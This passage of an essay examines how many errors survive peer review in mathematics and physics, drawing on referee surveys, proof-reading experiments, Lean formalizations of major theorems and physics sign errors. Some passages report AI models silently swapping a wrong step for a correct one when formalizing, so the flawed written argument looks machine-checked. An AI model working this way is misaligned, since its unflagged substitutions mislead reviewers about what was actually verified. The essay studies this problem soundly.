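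Even so, referees had presumably passed all 28 faulty papers, and one attentive specialist then found something wrong in each. That is hard to reconcile with the view that refereeing removes most errors. An informal count from 2026 is lower but of the same order of magnitude. According to Bernstein, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez reported an error in one theorem from a 2023 paper and alluded to errors in four more papers, out of a few dozen.

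### What referees do

Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who work for publishers, and collected about 100 technical referee reports. Most papers get one technical referee, because editors think it wasteful to have two people do such slow work. The interviewees said refereeing a paper usually takes eight to ten hours, compared with two to six in other disciplines, though some had spent fifty hours on a paper, or six weeks on nothing else. The editors came mainly from higher-ranked journals, and several suspected that lower-ranked journals do hardly any refereeing.

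Eight hours is not enough to check thirty pages of new mathematics line by line, and most referees do not try. They work out the structure of the argument, then closely read the parts where the difficulty has to be. One interviewee said that with a well-known problem he can open a seventy-page paper at page 37, because he has worked on the problem and knows where the hard part must come. Referees also slow down when a result seems too strong for the methods used, or when the writing suddenly becomes vague. They skip what looks routine. One referee of a 34-page paper read the first part carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second.

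This is an efficient way to catch errors where experts expect them, but Kempe's error was not in such a place. Each swap was a correct use of a sound method, and a referee who had just checked the four-neighbour case would have had little reason to look harder at the five-neighbour case. Greiffenhagen points out that mistakes may survive in the very parts that referees find plausible.

Referees know who wrote the paper at nearly all mathematics journals, and they scrutinize a new PhD's work more closely than that of an author with a long record. They trust experts less outside their usual area, and they know that some authors are careless. So Voevodsky's complaint about trusted authors accurately describes a policy that editors defend. One editor told Greiffenhagen that the process would break down if every paper had to meet the standard applied to beginners.

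Referees seldom find a mistake that destroys a result. Much more often they find a *gap*, a place where they cannot see how one line leads to the next. Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, use the philosopher Don Fallis's account of where gaps come from. An author may have worked out the details and omitted them to save space, may never have checked them, or may have in mind an argument that is not a proof. The referee cannot tell these cases apart and has to ask. Usually the author can fill the gap. Occasionally the author cannot and withdraws the paper. Now and then the author remains sure of the proof, but the referee can neither follow it nor say what is wrong. One editor could not get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not found the mistake.

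Editors report that referees check proofs unevenly. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010), Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and got 13 replies. Of the eleven who answered the question, six thought a referee should check all the proofs in detail and five thought checking some of them was enough. One of the six added that in practice he was happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness, with averages of 61% at the top journals and 43% at those in the middle rank. These are impressions from a few people, but editors have no obvious motive to understate how well their own referees check.

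Geist and colleagues also measured agreement between referees with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They used data from conferences because journals rarely use two referees. Kappa was 0.78 at the one purely mathematical conference in their data and between 0.20 and 0.56 at seven in theoretical computer science. It averaged 0.13 in comparable data from neuroscience and information science. As with the NeurIPS committees, these figures measure agreement about whether to accept a paper, not about its errors. At the computer science conferences, a referee may openly report not having checked the details.

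Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians in leading American departments, who said they usually read published proofs for insight rather than to check them. 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it. In *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, Dreher and Heinze (2018) warn that more than half of that sample had never refereed a paper. They surveyed 243 mathematicians who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious research institute in Germany, most of whom had refereed at least three times. On average, these mathematicians agreed most strongly with relying on their own step-by-step check and least with relying on a journal. Mathematicians seem to lose some faith in refereeing once they have done it. Full professors trusted journals less than postdocs did, and experienced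 referees trusted them less than people who had never refereed, although there were only seven of the latter.

Referees leave the responsibility for correctness to authors, but many readers take publication as evidence that somebody has checked the proof. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that errors usually surface when someone tries to use a result or prove it another way, and that the author is most often the one who finds them. They were confident that mistakes in important papers get caught this way, though the mistake in Roos's theorem took four decades to catch.

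### Do mathematicians agree on whether a proof is valid?

The practices just described would explain many missed errors by a lack of time and attention. Several experiments have removed that explanation by giving mathematicians a proof short enough to check completely.

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008), eight research mathematicians thought aloud about up to eight arguments in number theory. They disagreed about one that was meant to show that if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*. The argument is essentially that *n*² = 3*x*, so *n* · *n* = 3*x*, so 3 divides *n*. The conclusion is true, but the last step needs the fact that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Like Newton's argument about the dice, this one never uses the property that makes its conclusion true, in this case that 3 is prime. If 3 were replaced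 with 4, the same steps would lead to the false conclusion that 4 divides 2, since 2² is a multiple of 4.

All eight noticed the missing fact. Five judged the proof invalid, two judged it valid, and one declined to decide. They disagreed about what the author could take for granted. Weber had told them the author was a student on an introductory course, and several said they would accept the same lines from a colleague.

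Weber also recorded how the readers dealt with single steps. They considered 225 and accepted 122 at once. They accepted another 77 after pausing, and in 19 of those cases they were satisfied by trying examples. In two of the 19, one example was enough. Trying examples is sensible, since a false claim often fails on small numbers. But it tests whether the claim is true, not whether it follows from the earlier steps, so a reader who relies on it will tend to accept a faulty proof of a true statement.

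In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England as they read six short proofs. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes.

| Argument | Mathematicians: valid | Mathematicians: invalid | Students: valid | Students: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three proofs with clear mistakes | 0, 0, 0 | 12, 12, 12 | 9, 11, 8 | 9, 7, 10 |
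| Multiple of 3, by contradiction | 7 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| Multiple of 3, the argument that divided Weber's group | 5 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Integral of 1/*x*, by a limit | 6 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The mathematicians were right about the clear mistakes 36 times out of 36, while the students did little better than chance. The mathematicians split almost evenly on the other three proofs. The last of these starts from the usual formula for the integral of *xᵏ*, which fails when *k* = −1, and lets *k* approach −1 to obtain the logarithm. The answer is correct, but the proof assumes without comment that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, and it cites "properties of *e*" without listing them. One mathematician worried that the definitions might be circular, and another thought the proof was probably valid but had a lot of assumptions "under the hood".

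Twelve people from one department are too few to show how common such splits are, so Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a single calculus proof. They too disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the proof than pure mathematicians. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most did not change their minds, apparently because they had already seen the gap and thought it acceptable.

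In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, however, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong agreement on those that used standard methods. The mathematicians disagreed about a proof that relied on a computer, which 62% accepted, and one that consisted of a picture, which 39% accepted, according to the figures in Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021). They also knew that these cases were unusual and that colleagues might judge them differently.

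The experiments support the optimists on one point, since mathematicians find plain mistakes in short proofs and agree that they are mistakes. They disagree about how much an author may leave out. In a textbook exercise, that is mostly a question of style, because everybody knows the result is true. In a research paper, the result may not be known to be true, and a subtle error would be in the omitted step. None of these experiments planted an error like Kempe's in a paper of realistic length, so none of them gives a detection rate for refereeing.

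### An audit that would settle the rate

Nobody has checked a random sample of refereed mathematics papers carefully enough to say how many are wrong. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published counterexamples to more than 30 claims about the classification of finite simple groups, but these cover only one topic. Automated counts of errors in arXiv papers mix refereed and unrefereed work.

An audit of 400 papers would give a useful answer if the auditors drew them at random from every field and from both weak and strong journals. If Bergman's rates are typical, a sample this size would estimate the share of papers with an incorrect result to within about three percentage points, and the share with any error to within about five. Two specialists would read each paper separately, and the overlap between their lists of errors would give a rough idea of how many errors both had missed.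 At fifty hours per reader, the project would be large for mathematics but feasible, taking 40,000 hours, or about 22 years for one person working full time.

The auditors would have to agree in advance on what counts as an error. The experiments suggest that two competent readers will otherwise report different things, one listing every omitted step and the other only false statements. The auditors would need separate totals for misprints, gaps the author can fill on request, wrong steps with a known repair, and false results. Authors should be able to answer each report, since some reported errors will be false alarms. It would also help to slip in a few papers with a planted error like Kempe's, to measure each reader's detection rate.

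Human auditors may miss the same errors the referees missed, so a smaller sample, perhaps forty of the four hundred, should also be formalized. The formalizer, human or machine, would have to log every departure from the printed argument, because silently replacing a bad step would produce a correct proof and leave no record that the published one was wrong.

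## Mathematics: does the theorem survive when its proof fails?

Referees evidently let many faulty proofs through. De Millo, Thurston and, more recently, Buzzard could accept this and still trust the literature, because they expect a theorem that people use to be true even when its published proof is wrong. In October 2026, Axiom Math ran the largest test of that expectation so far by translating the longest proof in mathematics into Lean.

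### An audit of 15,000 pages

A group is a collection of transformations in which any two performed in succession equal a single member of the collection, and the inverse of every member is also in the collection. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite groups break down into *simple* groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups lists all of these simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups (the even permutations of five or more objects), sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Most of the difficulty is in proving that the list is complete.

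About a hundred mathematicians wrote that proof over several decades, in more than 500 articles. Daniel Gorenstein, who organized much of the work, dated its completion to February 1981. Hales recounts in *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) that Jean-Pierre Serre objected for years that it was not yet a theorem, and Serre was right. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith needed seven years and two books to close the biggest gap, according to the magazine Plus. When they finished in 2004, Aschbacher wrote that to his knowledge this was the last gap. Yet a 1986 paper contained a flaw that nobody reported for 22 years.

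Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say they followed the first-generation proof, meaning the original papers rather than the revised version that group theorists have been writing since. Most of the problems found were misprints, wrong table entries or missing hypotheses. But in 34 places, or about once every 440 pages, the formalizers had to depart from the published record in a way they considered noteworthy.

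These numbers do not give an error rate. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives a different count from Axiom: 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. If those 47 are out of the 500 articles, fewer than one in ten had an error. But the blueprint that Axiom first gave its agents draws on only 139 papers and books, and 47 out of 139 is about a third, close to Bergman's figure. Either way, the count is a minimum, because the agents only needed a valid proof of each result and could find an easier way around a bad step without noticing the error.

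### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious of the 34 problems was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which deals with an obstacle to recognizing simple groups.

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group, apart from the cyclic ones, has an even number of elements. Such a group must contain an *involution*, a non-identity element *t* that is its own inverse. Richard Brauer had already proposed identifying simple groups from the *centralizer* of an involution, the set of elements that commute with *t*. This is difficult because a centralizer may contain a piece of odd size with no counterpart in the whole group.

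*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) gives the exact definition. Let *O*(*G*) be the largest normal subgroup of *G* with an odd number of elements, and let *C*(*t*) be the centralizer of an involution *t*. (A subgroup is normal if relabelling its elements by any symmetry in *G* gives the same subgroup back.) Then *G* is *unbalanced* if *O*(*C*(*t*)) is not contained in *O*(*G*) for some *t*.

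Take the group of even permutations of seven objects, for example, and let *t* swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Twenty-four permutations in the group commute with *t*, and they form its centralizer. Each of them maps the set {5, 6, 7} to itself, so the three rotations of 5, 6 and 7 form a normal subgroup of odd size in the centralizer. The whole group is unbalanced because it is simple, and its only normal subgroup of odd size, which contains just the identity, doesn't include all these rotations.

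The theorem, which Gilman and Solomon stated as a conjecture in 1979, restricts how this can happen. If *G* is unbalanced, the odd-sized piece acts on a component of *G* whose simple part is a group of Lie type over a number system of odd size, an alternating group on an odd number of objects, or one of two exceptions. Group theorists can then deal with these cases separately.

A proof that John Walter published in 1986 relied on a closure claim, which says that applying some operation to groups in a class always gives groups in the same class. According to a Chinese press account, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the claim fails for PSL₂(49), a group of two-by-two matrices over the number system with 49 elements. PSL₂(49) has 58,800 elements, while the largest sporadic group has about 8 × 10⁵³. Any specialist who thought of trying PSL₂(49) could probably have found the counterexample,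 but nobody seems to have done so for 40 years.

Axiom's team worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had helped build the classification, to prove the Unbalanced Group Theorem without repairing the closure claim. They used a theory Solomon had developed in 1976 to prove a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", which gave them another route to the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Both the Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification are true.

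Walter's theorem survived, but the claim he used to prove it did not. His error counts as repairable if the theorem is taken as his conclusion, and as a published false result if the claim is. The classification as a whole is similar, since Axiom refuted 30-odd claims in its literature but the main theorem is correct. A mathematician can safely cite the classification but takes more risk in borrowing a lemma from one of its papers.

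### Statements that failed when somebody formalized them

Bertram Huppert's textbook on finite groups, a standard reference, misstates the theorem that gives L. E. Dickson's list of all the subgroups of PSL₂(*pᶠ*), where *p* is a prime. The AI system that *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes found counterexamples to the textbook's version while formalizing group theory.

Some subgroups on the list combine a group of size *pᵐ* with a cyclic group of size *t*. As printed, *t* must divide both (*pᵐ* − 1)/*d* and *pᶠ* − 1, where *d* is 2 if *p* is odd. The *d* belongs under the second number instead, so *t* must divide both *pᵐ* − 1 and (*pᶠ* − 1)/*d*. With *p* = 3, *f* = 2 and *m* = 1, the printed rule requires *t* to divide 1, so it allows only *t* = 1. The corrected rule also allows *t* = 2, which divides both 2 and 4.

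PSL₂(9) does have a subgroup with *t* = 2. The group has the same structure as the group of even permutations of six objects. There, the permutation that rotates 1, 2 and 3 and the one that swaps 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 together generate a subgroup of size 3 × 2 = 6. The printed list was therefore incomplete, but moving one symbol corrects it.

A lemma by Norbert Roby could not be corrected so easily. It concerns *divided powers*, which stand in for expressions such as *xⁿ*/*n*! in settings where dividing by *n*! is impossible. Crystalline cohomology, a tool that number theorists have used since the 1970s, depends on divided powers. In 2024, mathematicians formalizing the theory in Lean got stuck on Lemma 8 of a paper Roby had published 48 years earlier, in 1976. Buzzard wrote that the lemma "seems to be false", as Bernstein records, and also mentioned errors in a 1978 appendix on the same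 subject by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus. Crystalline cohomology survived because specialists could prove what it needed in another way.

Sometimes the conclusion is true but relies on something the author never stated or proved. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem concerns people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. Suppose their current probabilities for some event are *common knowledge*, meaning that everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022) explains that those probabilities must then be equal, however much the evidence differs.

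The usual proof is short. Let *H* be the event, *P* the shared starting probability, and *M* the smallest event that is common knowledge between two people. The first person's possible observations divide *M* into pieces, and on each piece that person gives *H* the same probability, *a*. Adding up the pieces gives *P*(*H* and *M*) = *a* × *P*(*M*). If the second person gives *H* probability *b*, the same reasoning gives *P*(*H* and *M*) = *b* × *P*(*M*), so *a* = *b*.

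The last step is valid only if *P*(*M*) is not zero. A reader supplies that condition without noticing, but Lean does not accept the step until somebody assumes or proves the condition. Ruize Chen and colleagues formalized the theorem in a paper listed in *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics. The paper's subtitle calls the work "assumption accounting". The agreement theorem remains true once all its conditions are explicit.

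*EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalize economics papers, had a similar case. A theorem about fairness to producers needed the extra assumption that certain probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1. The formalizers recorded this as an added assumption, not as an error, which seems right for a condition hardly any reader would dispute. Counting every such condition as an error would make the error rate in mathematics look much higher than it is.

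### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians had used most of the theorems discussed so far for decades before anybody formalized them. They had no such experience with the results in the 722 AI-produced manuscripts, on 372 problems, that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over the sign error described earlier. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reviewed the release on 10 October and reported that another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which they considered normal for research at this level. In total, 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release, were withdrawn or needed repairs. On 12 November Buzzard still counted three withdrawals. Few people can have read most of the manuscripts closely so soon after the release, so a low figure is unsurprising, and it is too early to compare it with the rates Bergman found by careful reading.

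The three withdrawals provide almost no evidence about how reliable the other manuscripts are. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, and a complete formal proof would have exposed a wrong sign if the argument depended on it. But the withdrawals had a single cause, and only about 45% of the manuscripts had any Lean code, so one error placed at random had a better than even chance of falling in a manuscript without code.

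These cases show why a new theorem is more vulnerable to an error in its proof than an old one. When Walter's argument failed, group theorists had independent reasons to believe his theorem and related work they could use to build a new proof. The sign error left the three results unproved. They may still be true, but nobody had used them or derived them another way.

### What a machine check leaves to people

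Leech and colleagues also reported that 42% of the release came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, a check Lean cannot do itself.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog Xena, gives a two-line example that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier.

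Buzzard found that around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said the code covered the main results, so these were not false claims. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed it did.

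The formal statement of the classification needs serious study in its own right. The file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines of Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. Independent experts told Quanta that they were satisfied with Axiom's formalizations, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

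That evidence guards against definitions that leave out a group. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, mistakenly described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the formal theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a definition admitted extra groups, the statement that every simple group is on the list would still be provable, so people need to check for definitions that are too broad.

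A theorem can have a valid formal proof even when the written argument for it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who checked only that Lean accepted the file would think that the original argument was correct.

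The same thing can happen in research. Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with the corresponding Lean code. The paper proves that a solution can become infinite in finite time. One lemma bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs *m* + 5. The paper's method leaves a sum of terms (1 + |*k*|)⁻³ over a two-dimensional grid, while the Lean proof sums (1 + |*k*|)⁻⁴. Both sums converge, so the written step looks sound too, and the extra derivative probably makes no difference because the input is smooth. The second mismatch is more substantial, because the Lean code reaches a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a method that avoids a published theorem the paper relies on.

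Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean checked only the theorem and its formal proof, so the paper's own lemmas still need a referee. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result about all possible texts, so a specialist can still compare a particular lemma with its formal version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

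*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes work that an author did with AI systems in August of that year. Formalizing the proof in Lean exposed gaps that several AI reviews had missed. The AI model writing the Lean code repaired the gaps, but a comparison eight days later showed that two branches of the main theorem still depended on hypotheses that did not follow from the paper's assumptions. Lean had accepted the code because the code assumed those hypotheses.

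Finally, the checker can be wrong. Lean's *kernel* is the small part of the program that approves each step of a proof. A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets the kernel approve a contradiction, from which any statement follows. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

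The bogus proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs, but because of an unrelated bug. Lean failed to inspect one expression, while nanoda inspected it but accepted it because of a fault that its developers had already fixed. A mathematician is unlikely to trigger either bug by accident, since the proof had to send a specially built definition directly to the kernel. OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which found several, all of which nanoda would have caught.

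In September the security company Trail of Bits showed that a fault outside the kernel could also make a bogus proof appear valid. Its example, in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), relied on a feature that trusts Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. People could see this in Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof, but only if they asked for the list.

Rechecking a large proof also takes a powerful computer. Buzzard's ran out of memory on Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, so he borrowed a machine from Anthropic with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Still, bugs in the checker are the least worrying of these limits, because people can rerun an old proof on a corrected version of Lean or on a second checker. They don't need to understand the mathematics to do that, as they would to decide whether 5,600 lines of definitions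 are right.

### Do conclusions outlast their arguments?

The well-known cases support Thurston's view. The classification and Fermat's Last Theorem both survived translation into Lean. So did the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which says that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 and repaired several problems in it, and the result was more than 500 pages long. Quanta reports that a formal verification was complete by 10 November 2026.

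However, people chose to formalize these theorems because they were important, and experts were already nearly sure they were true. These successes are weak evidence about whether a result in a specialist journal with few readers is true.

Evidence from more ordinary papers is less comforting. In Bergman's reviews, 11 of the 28 papers with an error had an incorrect result. Gen Nakamura and Gunther Uhlmann withdrew the 1994 theorem in *Inventiones Mathematicae* and could not prove its global version. Daniel Biss and Benson Farb said that the 2005 theorem should count as an open problem. Bernstein's list also includes Daniel Litt's account of trying to prove a conjecture and running into one wrong recent paper after another.

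A list of failed theorems is biased the other way, because an author who can repair a proof has little reason to publicize the repair. In a discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Buzzard said that a very senior colleague usually prints the corrections to one paper at the end of the next. Another participant had found an original paper with more than 100 citations and asked whose job it was to trace the damage from its error, and the answer was "nobody". Both the repairs and the consequences of the failures are hard to count.

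On present evidence, the view that a theorem survives when its proof fails is probably right about theorems that many people use, but doubtful as a general claim about published statements. The classification supports both conclusions, since its main theorem is true but more than 30 of the claims around it are false. Many of those claims may need only an added hypothesis or a corrected table, as Huppert's did. That would reassure mathematicians, but it would not help a reader who had already used the printed version.

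A random sample of papers would answer the question better than another famous theorem. The auditors would formalize each paper's main statement, check that the formal version matches the printed one, and have AI systems look for a proof or a counterexample. AI systems tend to find a different proof from the written one, which makes AI formalization a poor test of the written argument. That tendency is an advantage here, because any valid proof would show that the conclusion is true. The auditors would have to report undecided statements separately, because failure to find a proof does not show that a theorem is false.

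If Bergman's rate is typical, the 400-paper audit proposed earlier would contain about 133 faulty papers, enough to estimate the share with a false conclusion to within about eight percentage points. Thurston expects conclusions to survive mainly where people use them, so testing his explanation would mean comparing heavily cited papers with neglected ones. Making that comparison to within ten points would require about 1,100 papers in all. If false conclusions were just as common in the heavily cited papers, then use would not filter them out as De Millo and Thurston thought. The work is becoming more practical. Anthropic's researchers said in November 2026 that formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem now took 30 hours instead of 11 days.

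## Physics: does measurement expose a faulty derivation?

Mathematicians learn that a theorem is false when somebody proves the opposite or finds a counterexample. Physicists have another way to find errors, because many of their derivations end in a number that somebody can measure. Polykarp Kusch shared the 1955 Nobel Prize in Physics for measuring the electron's magnetism. In his Nobel lecture, *The magnetic moment of the electron* (1955), he said that agreement with experimental data determines whether a theory validly describes the universe. If so, a faulty derivation should not last long once an experiment tests it.

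Kusch later described a limit to this in *The Electron Dipole Moment* (1966), where he wrote that physicists had accepted the theoretical value of the electron's magnetism as "gospel truth". Equipment available in 1939 could have shown that the real value is about 0.1% higher, but nobody questioned the theoretical value until after the war. A 1934 measurement on neon had given 2.5017 for a quantity whose theoretical value was 2.5000 and whose accepted value is now 2.5012. Because the measurement had an uncertainty of 0.0016, it was taken to agree with the theory.

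### An arithmetical error in the electron's magnetism

Physicists describe a particle's magnetism by a number called *g*. Paul Dirac's 1928 theory gives *g* = 2 for the electron. The actual value is slightly larger, and the difference is usually stated as the *anomaly*, (*g* − 2)/2. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact, gives the anomaly as a series in powers of α/π, where α measures the strength of electromagnetism and α/π is about 0.00232. Julian Schwinger calculated the first term, ½(α/π), in 1947.

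Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll published the second term in 1950, after working through seven diagrams that each stand for a difficult integral. They got −2.973(α/π)², about nine times the correct figure of −0.328(α/π)². Styer (2012) points out in *Calculation of the anomalous magnetic moment of the electron* that their paper claimed two independent calculations as a check. The paper had also passed a referee. Kroll said in 1986 that the errors were arithmetical and that he and Karplus had made some internal checks, "but not nearly enough".

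| | Anomaly of the electron |
|---|---|
| Schwinger's first term alone | 0.0011614 |
| With Karplus and Kroll's second term | 0.0011454 |
| With the corrected second term | 0.0011596 |
| Measured in 1956 | 0.001168 ± 0.000005 |
| Measured in 1971 | 0.0011596577 ± 0.0000000035 |

The mistake shifted the prediction by about 0.000014. The first measurements, by Kusch and Henry Foley, had uncertainties of 0.00003 to 0.00005, so they could not have revealed it. The 1956 measurement could, because it lay more than four times its uncertainty away from Karplus and Kroll's value. (Todorov (2018), in *From Euler's play with infinite series to the anomalous magnetic moment*, prints an uncertainty ten times smaller, but his own comparison with the 1971 result implies the one in the table.)

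The mismatch led André Petermann in Geneva to recheck the calculation, and in 1957 he found a mistake in one of the integrals. Schwinger had meanwhile derived a limit that Karplus and Kroll's result violated, and he gave the problem to his student Charles Sommerfield. Todorov describes this work as quite independent of Petermann's, so theorists would probably have caught the error soon even without the new measurement.

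The 1956 measurement also could not determine the correct second term. The corrected term changes the anomaly by less than 0.000002, well inside the measurement's uncertainty, so a second term of zero fitted the data at least as well. Physicists had reason to believe the corrected coefficient, −0.328, because Petermann and Sommerfield had derived it separately. An experiment precise enough to test it came 14 years later.

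### The wrong sign in the muon calculation

The muon is like the electron but about 200 times heavier. Predicting its anomaly requires adding contributions from hadrons, the particles that contain quarks. In one of these contributions, *hadronic light-by-light scattering*, photons interact with each other through short-lived hadrons, chiefly the neutral pion. Knecht and Nyffeler (2001), in *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2*, explain that experimenters had too little data on how pions couple to photons to determine even the pion's part. Theorists had to calculate that part from models, and experimenters could test it only by measuring the muon's total anomaly, of which it is a small part.

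In 2001 an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York reported a total 2.6 standard deviations above the prediction. Chance alone produces a gap that large about one time in a hundred, and physicists began to discuss whether unknown particles were responsible. The prediction included a negative light-by-light term based on two evaluations. Masashi Hayakawa and Toichiro Kinoshita had published −79 × 10⁻¹¹ in *Pseudoscalar pole terms* (1998), and another group −92 × 10⁻¹¹. A third group had also found that the dominant part was negative.

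Knecht and Nyffeler thought the hadronic terms needed a closer look before anybody drew conclusions about new physics. They were also uneasy that both groups with a full evaluation had at some stage changed the sign of their result, for reasons that were hard to follow. They recalculated the pion's contribution, using more algebra and less numerical integration. With the same model of the pion as Hayakawa and Kinoshita, they got +56 × 10⁻¹¹, where the earlier answer was −56 × 10⁻¹¹.

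Hayakawa and Kinoshita (2001), in *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution to the muon g-2*, traced the sign difference between their result and Knecht and Nyffeler's. They repeated their own calculation and got the negative sign again. Then they ran Knecht and Nyffeler's formula through their own integration program and got the positive one. The integration was therefore sound, and the sign must have changed earlier, in algebra they had done with a program called FORM, whereas Knecht and Nyffeler had used REDUCE.

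The algebra involves a symbol, ε, that equals +1 or −1 depending on the order of its four indices. Multiplying ε by itself and summing over all 24 orders should give −24, because in relativity the time direction carries the opposite sign to the three space directions. REDUCE gave −24, but FORM gave +24 because Hayakawa and Kinoshita had overlooked a convention in the program. They had tried several methods of extracting the answer, including Knecht and Nyffeler's, but all of them gave the same wrong sign because they all used FORM.

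A 1985 paper by Kinoshita and others had the right sign only because two sign errors, the FORM error and another, cancelled. When Kinoshita and his colleagues corrected the other error in the mid-1990s, their result had the wrong sign.

With the sign reversed, Hayakawa and Kinoshita put the whole light-by-light term at +90 × 10⁻¹¹, and the gap between theory and experiment fell to 1.6 standard deviations. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. A 2002 conference review, *Hadronic light-by-light scattering contribution to the muon g-2*, reported that the other full evaluation also needed correcting, and it still gave the term an uncertainty of half its size.

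The wrong sign had lasted about six years. Brookhaven's measurement gave theorists a reason to look again, but they could not tell from the gap alone whether the cause was an experimental error, a mistake in one of the prediction's many terms or an undiscovered particle. The direction of the error also mattered, because it widened the gap. A mistake of the same size in the other direction would have brought the prediction closer to the measurement, and physicists would have taken the agreement as confirmation.

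Recalculation found the faulty step in both cases, but it works only if the second calculation doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. In *Everyone Makes Mistakes* (2001), Kinoshita recalls that Richard Feynman and his student Berman separately calculated a correction to muon decay and were satisfied when their results agreed. They later discovered that both had miscopied the same equation from the bottom of one page to the top of the next.

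In 1958 Kinoshita and Feynman spent two months separately calculating how often a pion decays into an electron. Their answers matched but differed from Berman's, which this time was right. Kinoshita and Feynman had both started from the same simplified formula, which wrongly used the electron's measured mass instead of a theoretical one. The mistake removed a correction of 3 to 4%, but experiments at the time were too imprecise to show whether the correction existed. Kinoshita found the mistake because Berman had started from a different formula and reached a different answer.

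### Von Neumann's argument against hidden variables

Some derivations in physics don't predict a number. One is an argument John von Neumann published in 1932 about what kinds of theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics generally gives only the probability of each measurement result. A *hidden variable* would be a further fact about a particle that fixes the results in advance. Von Neumann concluded that if hidden variables existed, quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false".

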